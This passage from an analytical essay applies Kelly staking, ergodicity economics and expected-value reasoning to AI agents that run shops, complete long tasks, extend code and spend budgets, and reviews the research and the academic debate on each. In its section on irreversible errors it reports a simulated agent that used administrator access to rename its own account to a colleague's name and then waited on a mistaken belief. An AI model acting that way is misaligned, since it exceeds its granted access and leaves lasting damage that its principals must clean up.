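Andon Labs operates machines and shops of its own. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000, and states that this figure is not profit. Sales of about $2,000 per machine don't show whether any of them could have paid for its own stock. The company has since put one agent, Luna, in charge of a shop with human employees and a three-year lease, and another, Mona, in charge of a café in Sweden. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, Mona generated sales of 44,000 kronor and accepted a loss on one event in return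 for exposure.

A three-year lease is a fixed cost like the vending machine's daily fee, but much larger. Rent and wages are due whether or not customers come, and the people and companies who signed the contracts owe the money even if the agent's account is empty. The principal can therefore lose more than the account's starting balance. A loss may also be worth accepting for a company that runs such shops as experiments, because the shop's balance doesn't include the value of what the company learns.

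### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that had to buy its computing time from its earnings would face ruin more directly, because it would stop working when the money ran out. In simulation, the computing time looks affordable. Andon Labs puts the cost of running GPT-6 Sol for a year of Vending-Bench 2 at $104, compared with a final balance of $14,428, and the cost of running GPT-6 Astra at $810.

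The few documented attempts with real customers are much less encouraging, and the only evidence for them is the agents' own posts or their owners' accounts. The agent samiopenlife reports spending $2,370 in 79 days, mostly on computing, and earning $50. Its budget of $30 a day came from outside, and its earnings would have covered less than two days. *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS* describes another agent, klaud-0x, whose task was to cover its monthly cost of $110. It had built a product but had no revenue, and its owner was still paying.

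In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner reports that the agent met its goal of turning $50 into $750, the price of a small computer. It began by selling a set of AI prompts and took in $3.55 on the first day. Downloads jumped on the second day, after the owner's Reddit post drew more than 200,000 views. Sales of a digital file depend on how many people hear about it, and having $500 instead of $50 would have made little difference to that. The computer is a form of reinvestment, but it would make returns compound only if owning it raised later income, and a single purchase isn't enough evidence of that.

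*I Helped Build an AI That Can Die* describes the clearest plan for compounding, a design for a trading agent that would spend its profits on more computing, use the computing to trade better, and so earn still more. If its balance reached zero, the system would delete it. The agent would have reason to limit its stakes both because its trading account would compound and because ruin would be permanent. However, the source contains no trading results.

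The design also depends on extra computing continuing to pay for itself. In the prediction-market trial discussed earlier, the amount of research a model did was not a strong predictor of its results. In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and gained about 2.9 times as much. The comparison is rough because these are different models. But if the same relationship held for a single agent, doubling its spending on computing would raise its earnings by only about 18%. If the agent kept reinvesting, extra computing would soon cost more than it brought in.

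## Repeated tool use and separate tasks

Many agents do a series of tasks for a company rather than trade or run a shop. They might fix a bug, research a question, settle a complaint or tidy a spreadsheet, and the company takes each result before assigning the next task. If a failure doesn't affect the next task, the agent has no balance that a loss could reduce. The company keeps the value of each success, as in the resets described earlier.

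### Tasks that start afresh

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, kept attempts separate in this way when they tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours each. Every attempt began with a fresh copy of the task's files, so if an agent wrecked the files in one attempt, they were intact in the next. A support agent's complaints are separate in the same way if it starts each one with the same permissions and an empty context (the text given to the model as input).

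Suppose such an agent can handle a complaint in two ways. The cautious way is worth 5 units every time. The bold way has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and is otherwise worth nothing, for an average of 6. Over 100 complaints, the cautious agent earns 500 units. The bold agent earns about 600, with a standard deviation of 49, and has about a 2% chance of finishing below 500. Over 1,000 complaints, the chance that the bold agent earns less than the cautious one is negligible.

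Repetition makes the favourable risk safer, as in the additive coin game, because an earlier failure doesn't reduce the value of the next success. A principal who cares only about the long run therefore has no reason to prefer the cautious approach.

The spread is wider if failures tend to occur together, for instance because the agent has misread the refund policy. A correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two complaints leaves the average at 600 but raises the standard deviation from 49 to about 162. The bold agent then finishes below 500 about a quarter of the time. Its returns are still additive, but the principal needs larger reserves.

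### Multiplied probabilities and multiplied returns

An agent's chance of completing a long task is the product of its chances of getting each step right. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 99%, it completes the task with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. This probability shrinks with each added step, like the balance in the coin game, but a completed task is still worth the full amount however many earlier runs failed. If that amount is 10 units, 100 runs yield about 366 units, with a standard deviation of 48.

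Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the product round to ask how long a task can be. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the success rate falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. The last column of the table gives this length for a success rate of 50%.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Value of 100 runs | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
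|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 133 ± 34 | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 366 ± 48 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 606 ± 49 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 905 ± 29 | 693 |

Halving an agent's error rate doubles the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. This makes reliability very valuable, and the expected value of a run already includes all of that benefit.

The product also shows how many steps checking saves. If the principal discovers an error only at the end and the agent has to start again, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step needs an average of about 273 steps to complete a 100-step task. With a perfect check after every ten steps, the agent repeats only the faulty block and needs about 111.

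Adding up results works better across separate tasks than across repeated attempts at one task. Khanal and colleagues cite a retail support test in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of tasks when given one attempt, and at 25% of tasks in all eight of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 2% of tasks. The model must therefore be far more reliable on some tasks than on others. Its average success rate is a fair guide to how it will handle a month of complaints, but a poor guide to whether it will help one difficult customer, however often it tries again. Smaller stakes wouldn't help that customer, so the principal has to find out which tasks the agent can do.

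### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant reliability on a task simple enough to rule out planning as the difficulty. They gave a model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn, including the first, to produce that result.

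Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To find what caused the rest, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no more resistant to it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps if the risk of error is the same at every step.

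Steps are hard to count in realistic work, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures tasks by how long a person would need. It uses results from METR, a research organisation that compares agents with people on software tasks. Ord proposes that each agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need, and therefore a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If so, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

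Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks and a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length. Ord considered the actual ratio, about a quarter, close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths across models, so agents failed on short tasks more often than their half-lives implied.

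The next simplest model, the Weibull curve, has a second parameter:

success rate at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k sets how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. A ratio of four corresponds to a k of roughly 0.8, and a ratio of six to roughly 0.6. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. Ord then withdrew the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He also warned that the data could not settle how agents behave at high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve.

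However, comparing short tasks with long ones may not reveal how risk changes during a task, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose the risk of failure is constant throughout each task, but the agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, and nearly all the ten-hour tasks it completes are from the easier half. If every task had the same risk, it would complete only 0.72^10, or about 4%, of ten-hour tasks. A curve fitted to these results would therefore make risk appear to fall during a task, although it is constant in every one.

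Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind (56% in the example). If an agent succeeds twice at the short task more often than once at the long one, its risk rises with task length. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose data clearly showed a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the data suggested a rising risk.

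That second result is fragile. In the newer release, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and the data can't confirm either assumption. If long tasks are harder per minute, the result would look the same as if the risk grew during the work.

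Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps in synthetic tasks, using nine models that were already old or small. A constant risk per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each tool call revealed only the next link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. A constant risk that gives 67% with eight links would give 82% with four and 45% with 16, so the average risk per link was higher in longer chains.

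Averages across models and tasks are especially unreliable here. Mittal reports a mean reliability of 61% per step and projects a 42% success rate for eight-step tasks, but eight steps at 61% each would give a success rate of only 2% (0.61^8). The two figures are compatible only if some combinations of model and task are far more reliable than others.

Human time also predicts an agent's performance better for some kinds of work than for others. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest coding tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A principal therefore needs success rates for the kind of work the agent will do, at the relevant task lengths.

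An agent's context carries over from one step to the next, and errors in it can lead to more errors. Clearing the context does not always help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped models that answered without reasoning, but in Mittal's tests, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Clearing the context can remove useful working along with the mistakes. Adding a memory of earlier steps did not improve performance on long tasks for any of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested, and it made some of them worse.

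But this stock disappears when the next task starts with an empty context. How the risk changes during a run affects that run's expected value, and the total value is still the sum of the values of the separate runs.

### The delivery robot and its lost future

Some failures end all later work as well as the current task. The delivery robot of Baumann and colleagues, described earlier, averages about 89 points a trip on the direct route, where each trip carries a 1% risk of destruction, and 80 on the safe route. If the routes are compared after the same number of trips, the safe one has the higher expected total from about the 23rd trip. But a direct trip takes 10 time steps and a safe one takes 20, so the direct route stays ahead for much longer if they are compared over the same amount of time.

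In T time steps, the safe robot makes T/20 trips and earns 4T points. The direct robot attempts T/10 trips, and each one pays only if the robot has survived until then. Its expected total is

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^(T/10))

| Time steps | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route | Chance that the direct robot still exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,622 | 800 | 82% |
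| 800 | 4,923 | 3,200 | 45% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 15% |
| 4,000 | 8,750 | 16,000 | 2% |

The safe route moves ahead at about 1,900 time steps. The gap then keeps growing, because the direct robot's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the period. The lost future income is the reason for caution, so no logarithm is needed.

A robot that can change routes does better still. In ten time steps, the direct route earns an average of 89.1 points and the safe route 40, so the direct route gains 49.1 points but reduces what the robot can expect to earn afterwards by 1%. The robot should therefore take the safe route until its remaining work is worth less than about 4,910 points, which happens roughly 800 time steps before it retires, and then switch to the direct route.

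The same threshold applies if the owner can replace the robot immediately. The direct route is worth taking if a new robot costs less than 4,910 points. A robot that cheap should take the direct route every time, even though each one will eventually be destroyed in the crowd.

### Errors that a restart can't undo

A software agent is easier to replace than a robot because the principal can start another copy in moments. The lasting losses are outside the agent, such as a deleted file that had no backup, or a payment or message sent to the wrong person.

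*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have cleared its false belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

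Restarting the agent that ran the *Wall Street Journal* kiosk would not have brought back the money it had spent. Restoring an agent to a saved state can even repeat the harm. Wang and colleagues note that under current methods, the agent may redo actions it had already completed, including payments.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model examine the records of 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, and in 72% of the runs the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A check before an irreversible step could therefore often have found such evidence. The sample consists only of failures, so it can't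 be used to estimate how often agents repair their own errors.

The robot's calculation also applies to such a step. Suppose that skipping a backup saves £2 of work but causes a data loss costing £50,000 once in 10,000 times. The expected loss is £5, so the agent should make the backup. If the data would cost £10,000 to replace, the expected loss is £1, and skipping the backup is better for a large company. The cost must include later income that the error would destroy, and harm to other people if the principal takes responsibility for it. Proportional caution matters again if the loss would take a large share of everything the principal owns.

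### Code that each change leaves behind

A coding agent's work does carry over when the agent keeps extending the same program. Programmers call shortcuts and clumsy design that slow later work "technical debt". *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) defines technical debt by the rework it causes, and cites earlier research that links higher debt to more bugs and slower delivery of new features.

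*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly had to extend their own code. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of the runs, and the code became more verbose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, meaning at least 10 independent paths through the function, rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over a run. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, writing nearly identical instructions for each of seven settings when one shared routine would have been enough.

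The rise from 3.6 to 23.7 complex functions over eight stages could be linear, with about 2.9 added per stage, or proportional, with growth of 31% per stage. The count halfway through would be about 14 if growth was linear and about 9 if it was proportional. The same comparison distinguishes steady from compounding profits in a vending business.

The difference matters for long projects. If each change increases the effort needed for later ones by 2% of the original effort, the 100th change takes about three times as much effort as the first. If the increase is 2% of the current effort, the 100th takes about seven times as much.

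Evidence from real projects supports part of the case for compounding. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks the technical debt that 302,600 AI-written changes brought into 6,299 software projects to see how much remains in the latest version, since debt can compound only if it persists. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adoption produced a large but temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in debt, which slowed later development.

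So the effort a change takes does depend on the existing stock of debt. This is a weaker claim than saying that the stock grows in proportion to its size. A team that slows down makes fewer changes and may therefore add debt more slowly, which would work against compounding. The slope test described earlier could determine whether debt compounds in a given project, using the debt in the code in place of the balance.

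*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation, assumes that technical debt rises by 2% to 13% with every new feature. If those percentages apply to the existing debt, it doubles after 35 features at the low end and after six at the high end. The range comes from a study by He and colleagues, in which AI assistance led to 28% more lines of code, 30% more warnings from code-checking software and 41% more complexity. The simulation subtracts the increase in code from each of the other two increases. But these figures compare development with and without AI assistance, not growth per feature. They also imply only about 1.6% more warnings per line, so most of the additional warnings came with the additional code.

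Even if debt compounds, a Kelly argument also requires random gains and losses in proportion to the stock. Suppose every change raises or lowers the speed of later work by 5%. By the rule given earlier, the mean speed reaches twice the typical speed only after about 550 changes. Steady growth in debt is a reason to tidy up early, and an expected-value calculation that includes later work already accounts for it. Spending 20 hours on tidying to save 15 minutes on each of the next 100 changes is worthwhile on any criterion.

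Tool use can also compound in the principal's favour when an agent's work speeds up its later work. A script that saves ten minutes on every later task gives a steady benefit. If each new script instead cuts the remaining time per task by 10%, ten scripts leave 35% of the original time, and the agent completes nearly three times as many tasks an hour. But the agent has to keep finding such improvements and have enough tasks to use them on.

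There is little evidence so far of such a spiral. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that coding agents sped up development substantially only in projects that had not used AI tools before, and that much of this gain came early. Code complexity and warnings increased even where development sped up little or slowed down.

### Token and call budgets

An agent's work also uses up tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for language models) and calls to other software. Wang and colleagues treat the budget for these as part of the task's specification, together with the goal and the actions that the agent may take. Although this budget shrinks during the run, successful steps don't add tokens to it. It is therefore an allowance, like that of the gambler who receives one dollar a week, and the agent should spend it where it adds the most expected value.

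Suppose an agent can make 1,000 calls a day, each run takes 100 calls, and 37% of runs earn the principal 10 units. Ten runs a day then earn 37 units on average. Limiting each run to a fixed share of the remaining calls would gain nothing, because tomorrow's allowance is the same whether today's runs succeed or fail. Within a run, keeping some calls in reserve is useful if the agent may need them to check its work or fix a mistake, and the principal can decide how many to reserve based on the expected value of finishing the task.

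The calculation changes if the agent's earnings pay for its next runs. Suppose a run costs 3 units and a success pays 10. Each run gains 0.66 units on average, or 22% of its cost. An agent with twice the money can buy twice as many runs, so its balance compounds. If all the runs bought at one time succeed or fail together, the Kelly formula limits spending to about 9% of the balance per round. If they are independent, an agent with a large balance can safely spend far more, just as Alice could spread her money over 100 tickets.

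## Whether compounding returns are a reason to maximise growth

When an agent's returns compound, the Kelly formula gives the stake that maximises long-run growth. Whether the principal should want to maximise growth is a separate question, which economists have argued about since the 1960s and physicists reopened more recently.

### The case from time

Peters and Gell-Mann note that a decision-maker lives through only one sequence of events. In their view, expected value matters only if the decision-maker belongs to a large group that pools its gains and losses, or if the quantity is ergodic. Neither condition holds for the balance of an agent that plays the multiplicative coin game alone. They therefore propose defining rationality as maximising the growth rate over time.

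On this view, an agent's attitude to risk depends less on its taste than on its circumstances, because it can't choose how the results of the gambles it accepts combine. The same agent should maximise expected gain when returns are additive and the expected logarithm of its wealth when they are multiplicative.

Utility theory leaves people free to value money in many ways. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, objects that this freedom "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". He points out that Bernoulli accepted Cramer's proposal, the square root of wealth, as an alternative to the logarithm. In the multiplicative coin game, a player who maximises the expected square root of the balance stakes 50% of it each round, which is the critical share.

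Peters and Gell-Mann exclude gambles that have no aftermath, such as a coin toss just before the player's death. They consider such cases unusual, because someone who loses a house can't bet it again. These cases are less unusual among AI agents. For example, an agent is close to this situation if its account closes tonight and the proceeds go to a much richer principal.

### Four principals and one coin

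Suppose the account holds everything the principal owns, and the agent will toss the coin 100 times, staking the same share of the balance each time. The best share depends on what the principal wants from the final balance.

| What the principal maximises | Best stake | Mean final balance | Median final balance | Runs that end ahead | Runs that lose more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected balance | 100% | 131 × start | 0.005 × start | 14% | 82% |
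| Expected square root of the balance | 50% | 11.8 × start | 1.0 × start | 46% | 38% |
| Expected logarithm of the balance | 25% | 3.5 × start | 1.9 × start | 69% | 14% |
| Expected value of −1/balance | 12.5% | 1.9 × start | 1.6 × start | 82% | 2% |

If two players bet on the same tosses, one staking everything and the other staking the Kelly fraction of 25%, the all-in player finishes with more in about 4% of runs. Those are the runs with at least 59 heads.

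Even so, a linear principal, who maximises the expected balance, compares the means in the table and prefers to stake everything. The logarithmic principal in effect compares the medians and prefers the Kelly stake. Neither has miscalculated, since they accept the same probabilities but value the rare enormous balances differently.

The most cautious principal in the table finds staking the Kelly fraction exactly as good as not playing. At a 25% stake, the average of 1/balance after one toss is ½ × (1/1.125 + 1/0.9) = 1 times its starting value.

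The four choices of stake remain different however long the game lasts. The final balance is a product of independent factors, one for each toss, so its expected square root is the product of the factors' expected square roots. The same stake maximises each of these, whether one toss remains or a million. The same reasoning applies to the balance itself and to its reciprocal.

The economist Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, sets out the general rule for a portfolio of one risky and one safe asset, which Robert Merton published in 1969:

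best stake = Kelly fraction / γ

Here γ is the principal's relative risk aversion, which is ½ for square-root utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for a utility of −1/balance. The rule is exact in Toda's continuous-time model and nearly exact for the coin. Maximising growth and maximising expected utility therefore give the same stake only when γ is 1.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a long horizon doesn't give every investor a reason to maximise growth. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971) disputes the belief that maximising the geometric mean at each stage approximately maximises expected final utility, whatever the investor's utility function. Fight Finance's teaching note *Coin flip games* reproduces his example, in which each dollar invested becomes $2.70 or 30 cents. The mean balance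 grows by 50% a round while the typical balance shrinks by 10%, so this is the same kind of bet as the coin above, with larger swings.

Samuelson accepted that the growth maximiser will almost certainly be ahead in the end, but he argued that an investor may care a great deal about what happens in the unlikely cases where it isn't.

Samuelson had made a related argument in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), which begins with a bet he offered some colleagues over lunch, to win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One colleague refused a single bet but said he would take 100, because he was then virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson replied that 100 bets also made it possible to lose $10,000. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to must also refuse the sequence. He advised the colleague to ask for 100 bets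 of $2 against $1 instead, because dividing a risk reduces it, while adding more risks of the same size does not.

The theorem applies only to people who would refuse a good bet at every level of wealth, and few people would. The economist Stephen Ross (1999) later showed that accepting long sequences of good bets is quite common under expected utility theory.

Samuelson also considered the rule of always choosing whichever option will more probably leave one better off, and showed that it can go round in circles. Take three options:

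- X wins 1 unit with a probability of 51% and otherwise loses 100.
- Y changes nothing.
- Z loses 1 unit with a probability of 51% and otherwise wins 100.

The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X wins its one unit and Z loses one, which happens 26% of the time. So the rule also ranks Z above X.

Ranking gambles by growth rate never produces such a circle, so this doesn't refute growth maximisation. It does undermine the popular argument that Kelly staking is better than all-in staking because it comes out ahead in 96% of runs, since choosing whichever option is more often ahead is not a sound rule in general.

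William Ziemba, who taught the Kelly method to several well-known investors, concedes most of this. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), he calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and illustrates them with a simulation in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake.

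| Strategy | Worst of 1,000 runs | Median | Mean | Runs that end ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly stake | $18 | $17,269 | $48,135 | 87% |
| Half the Kelly stake | $145 | $8,043 | $13,069 | 95% |

Even after 700 very favourable bets, one run in eight at the Kelly stake ended below its starting balance, and the worst lost 98%. Ziemba still recommends the method for long series of favourable bets, often with smaller stakes. He quotes Harry Markowitz, who said that in the long run the faster-growing portfolio eventually moves ahead and stays ahead for ever. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it.

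### A certain loss against a rare disaster

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, constructed a case in which maximising the growth rate means making a choice that almost nobody would make. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A, which has the higher growth rate, divides the money by 1,000 every round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies the money by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Process B has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million.

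Process A has a growth rate of −3 a round, measured in powers of ten. Process B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. A growth maximiser therefore chooses A and gives up the near-certain $10 million.

The example depends partly on its extreme numbers. A principal who treated every balance below one cent as equal to one cent would choose B, even by expected logarithm. A defender can also reply that three rounds are not a long run. Over millions of rounds, B's disaster would happen about once every 10,000 rounds and each time cancel 200,000 rounds of tenfold growth. But Doctor and colleagues point out that similar examples exist for any finite number of rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann fix the gamble and let the number of rounds grow, while their critics fix the number of rounds and then choose a disaster too rare to be likely within them. A principal who knows how many decisions an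 agent will make is in the critics' position. If the agent will make 500 decisions, a loss that occurs once in a million decisions can dominate its growth rate while barely affecting its likely results.

Doctor and colleagues also deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory weights each possible outcome of one person's decision by its probability, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average, over time or across parallel worlds. In their view, Peters's own theory needs an ergodicity assumption.

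Their broader complaint is that people spend along the way, rather than saving everything for a final balance, and want to avoid temporary shortages. Toda makes the same point by asking what growth maximisation recommends in a standard exercise for economics students, in which an investor earns, spends and invests over three periods. An agent can face the same difficulty. Suppose its principal must withdraw 95 units from a 100-unit account after the next toss of the coin. Staking the Kelly fraction could leave only 90, so the agent shouldn't stake more than 12.5% of the account, whatever the growth rate.

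Toda's main criticism, that the theory can't be tested, is weaker, because he himself derives from it the testable prediction that investors will hold the Kelly fraction of the risky asset.

### Growth as an assumption

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Ford and Kay describe the newer work as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification", and argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology.

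In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answered that the criticism rests on a misunderstanding. As they read it, Ford and Kay believe that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make its results trivial. They maintain that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory in laboratory experiments.

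After 1,000 tosses of the coin at the Kelly stake, the average growth per toss has a standard deviation of only 0.0035, but one standard deviation of luck still multiplies or divides the final balance by about 34. The agent faces little risk by then only if it cares about the growth rate rather than the money. The reply therefore shows that the theory deals with real uncertainty, but it doesn't give a reason to care about the growth rate.

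Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, shows where that reason has to enter. He asks which axioms a person's preferences must obey if the person is to act as a growth maximiser. Four of his axioms are close to those of ordinary expected utility theory:

- The person can rank all wealth processes consistently.
- No process is so good or so bad that a tiny amount of it outweighs everything else.
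- If the person prefers A to B, combining each with the same third process doesn't reverse the preference.
- More wealth is better.

These alone would allow any increasing utility function. Lawson then adds an "ergodicity axiom", under which the person ranks processes by the long-run average growth of a suitable transformation of wealth. That axiom removes the freedom to choose a utility function by assuming the goal in dispute. Lawson openly assumes that all agents want the highest growth over time. He also lists limitations, including that people live for a finite time and may not know the process that governs their wealth.

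The third axiom fits poorly with the effect of pooling on growth. A growth maximiser prefers holding cash to staking everything on one coin. But if it splits its wealth equally among three coins and rebalances after every round, its wealth grows at 1.6% a round, compared with only 1.1% if it replaces one of the coins with cash. So when it already holds two coins, it prefers a third coin to cash. Lawson's axioms are best read as setting out the assumptions, and may need revision before they describe an agent that diversifies.

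### The Copenhagen experiment

If people change their attitude to risk when the dynamics change, the theory at least describes real behaviour. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in what is now known as the Copenhagen experiment. Doctor and colleagues describe the design from an earlier version of the paper. Each participant received about 1,000 Danish kroner (roughly $150) at the start of each of two treatments. In each treatment, they chose 312 times between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes added or subtracted a sum of money in one treatment and multiplied the participant's current total in the other. At the end of each treatment, the experimenters drew ten of the choices at random and applied their results.

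Meder and colleagues estimated utility functions for the same people in both treatments, and found that they were close to linear with additive gambles and close to logarithmic with multiplicative ones. Growth maximisation predicts this shift. If the analysis treats each choice on its own, a person with one fixed utility function for money would not show it.

Doctor and colleagues mainly criticise that condition. Participants received only a final sum built from ten gambles, so a proper test would apply expected utility to that sum. The experimenters also replaced sequences that ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner, so the processes were not fully additive or multiplicative. Finally, multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds or find a calculation difficult. This could explain the extra caution without any concern for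 growth.

These are serious objections to the claim that the experiment refuted expected utility theory. But the difficulty of the calculations explains the direction of the change better than its size, because it gives no particular reason to expect people to end up near logarithmic utility.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues again found that the dynamics help to predict people's choices. The participants faced real consequences, and the analyses were registered in advance, which limits the freedom to pick a favourable one afterwards. But Peters and Hulme are co-authors, so the study isn't an independent replication.

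Even a perfect replication would show only how people choose. People also underestimate exponential growth, as Doctor and colleagues note, and nobody would deliberately design an agent to do the same. An agent acts for a principal, whose aims and other wealth may be very different from those of a laboratory volunteer.

The result is also a reason to doubt that the participants are models of good judgement. Someone with savings of 100,000 kroner who wanted it all to grow as fast as possible should have treated both kinds of gamble as nearly additive, because at most 4,000 kroner was at stake. A participant who began to value the experimental account logarithmically was maximising the growth of that account, but somewhat slowing the growth of their total wealth. A principal may not want an agent to do the same.

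### Bob's defence

Online forums have repeated much of this debate, with some useful additions. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* advises Bob, a gambler with a 60% chance of doubling his stake, to bet the Kelly fraction. A commenter replied that if Bob really wants the most money on average, he should bet everything every round. Over 100 rounds, his $100 would have an expected value of about $8.3 billion, all of it from the roughly 1 in 1.5 × 10²² chance that he wins every round. Bob would almost certainly end with nothing, but he wouldn't regret it, because he took the gamble he wanted. The commenter said the flaw in the story is that no real person values money that way.

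A reply to *Meetup Notes*, a write-up of two discussions of Peters's work, points out that someone who maximises expected money makes the same bet however far ahead they look. This answers a common defence of Kelly staking, that maximising expected value means looking only one step ahead. The usual derivation of the Kelly formula gives a different bet because it replaces all possible sequences of outcomes with a typical one, leaving out the lucky sequences that matter most to someone maximising expected money.

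*Kelly isn't about logarithmic utility* makes a similar objection to the phrase "growth rate". Measuring success by the ratio of two balances instead of their difference already introduces the logarithm, so the phrase is less neutral than it sounds.

The reply to *Meetup Notes* gives a different argument for the logarithm, based on selection. If many bettors reinvest for long enough, those who maximise growth will eventually hold nearly all the money. This may predict which trading agents survive in a market, but a principal needn't share the survivors' goals. The same writer considered maximising the median as a more general rule and rejected it, because under it a sure $100 would be no better than a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of being killed.

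The writer Gwern Branwen prefers to solve the specific problem, with its actual limits and number of rounds, by working backwards from the last decision. He analysed a 300-round coin game this way and found that the best bets were often near the Kelly fraction but sometimes very different, and that following the Kelly formula throughout gave up a substantial amount of money.

Suppose a linear principal betting on the 50%/40% coin can collect at most 100 times the starting balance, perhaps because no counterparty could pay more. Over 100 rounds, the expected payout from going all in then falls from 131 times the starting balance to about 3.0 times, while Kelly staking still yields about 3.5 times. The limit therefore gives the principal a reason for caution even if it doesn't care about growth. But a constant stake of 50% would yield about 7 times the starting balance, so the Kelly fraction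 doesn't maximise the expected payout either.

### The wish for a larger balance

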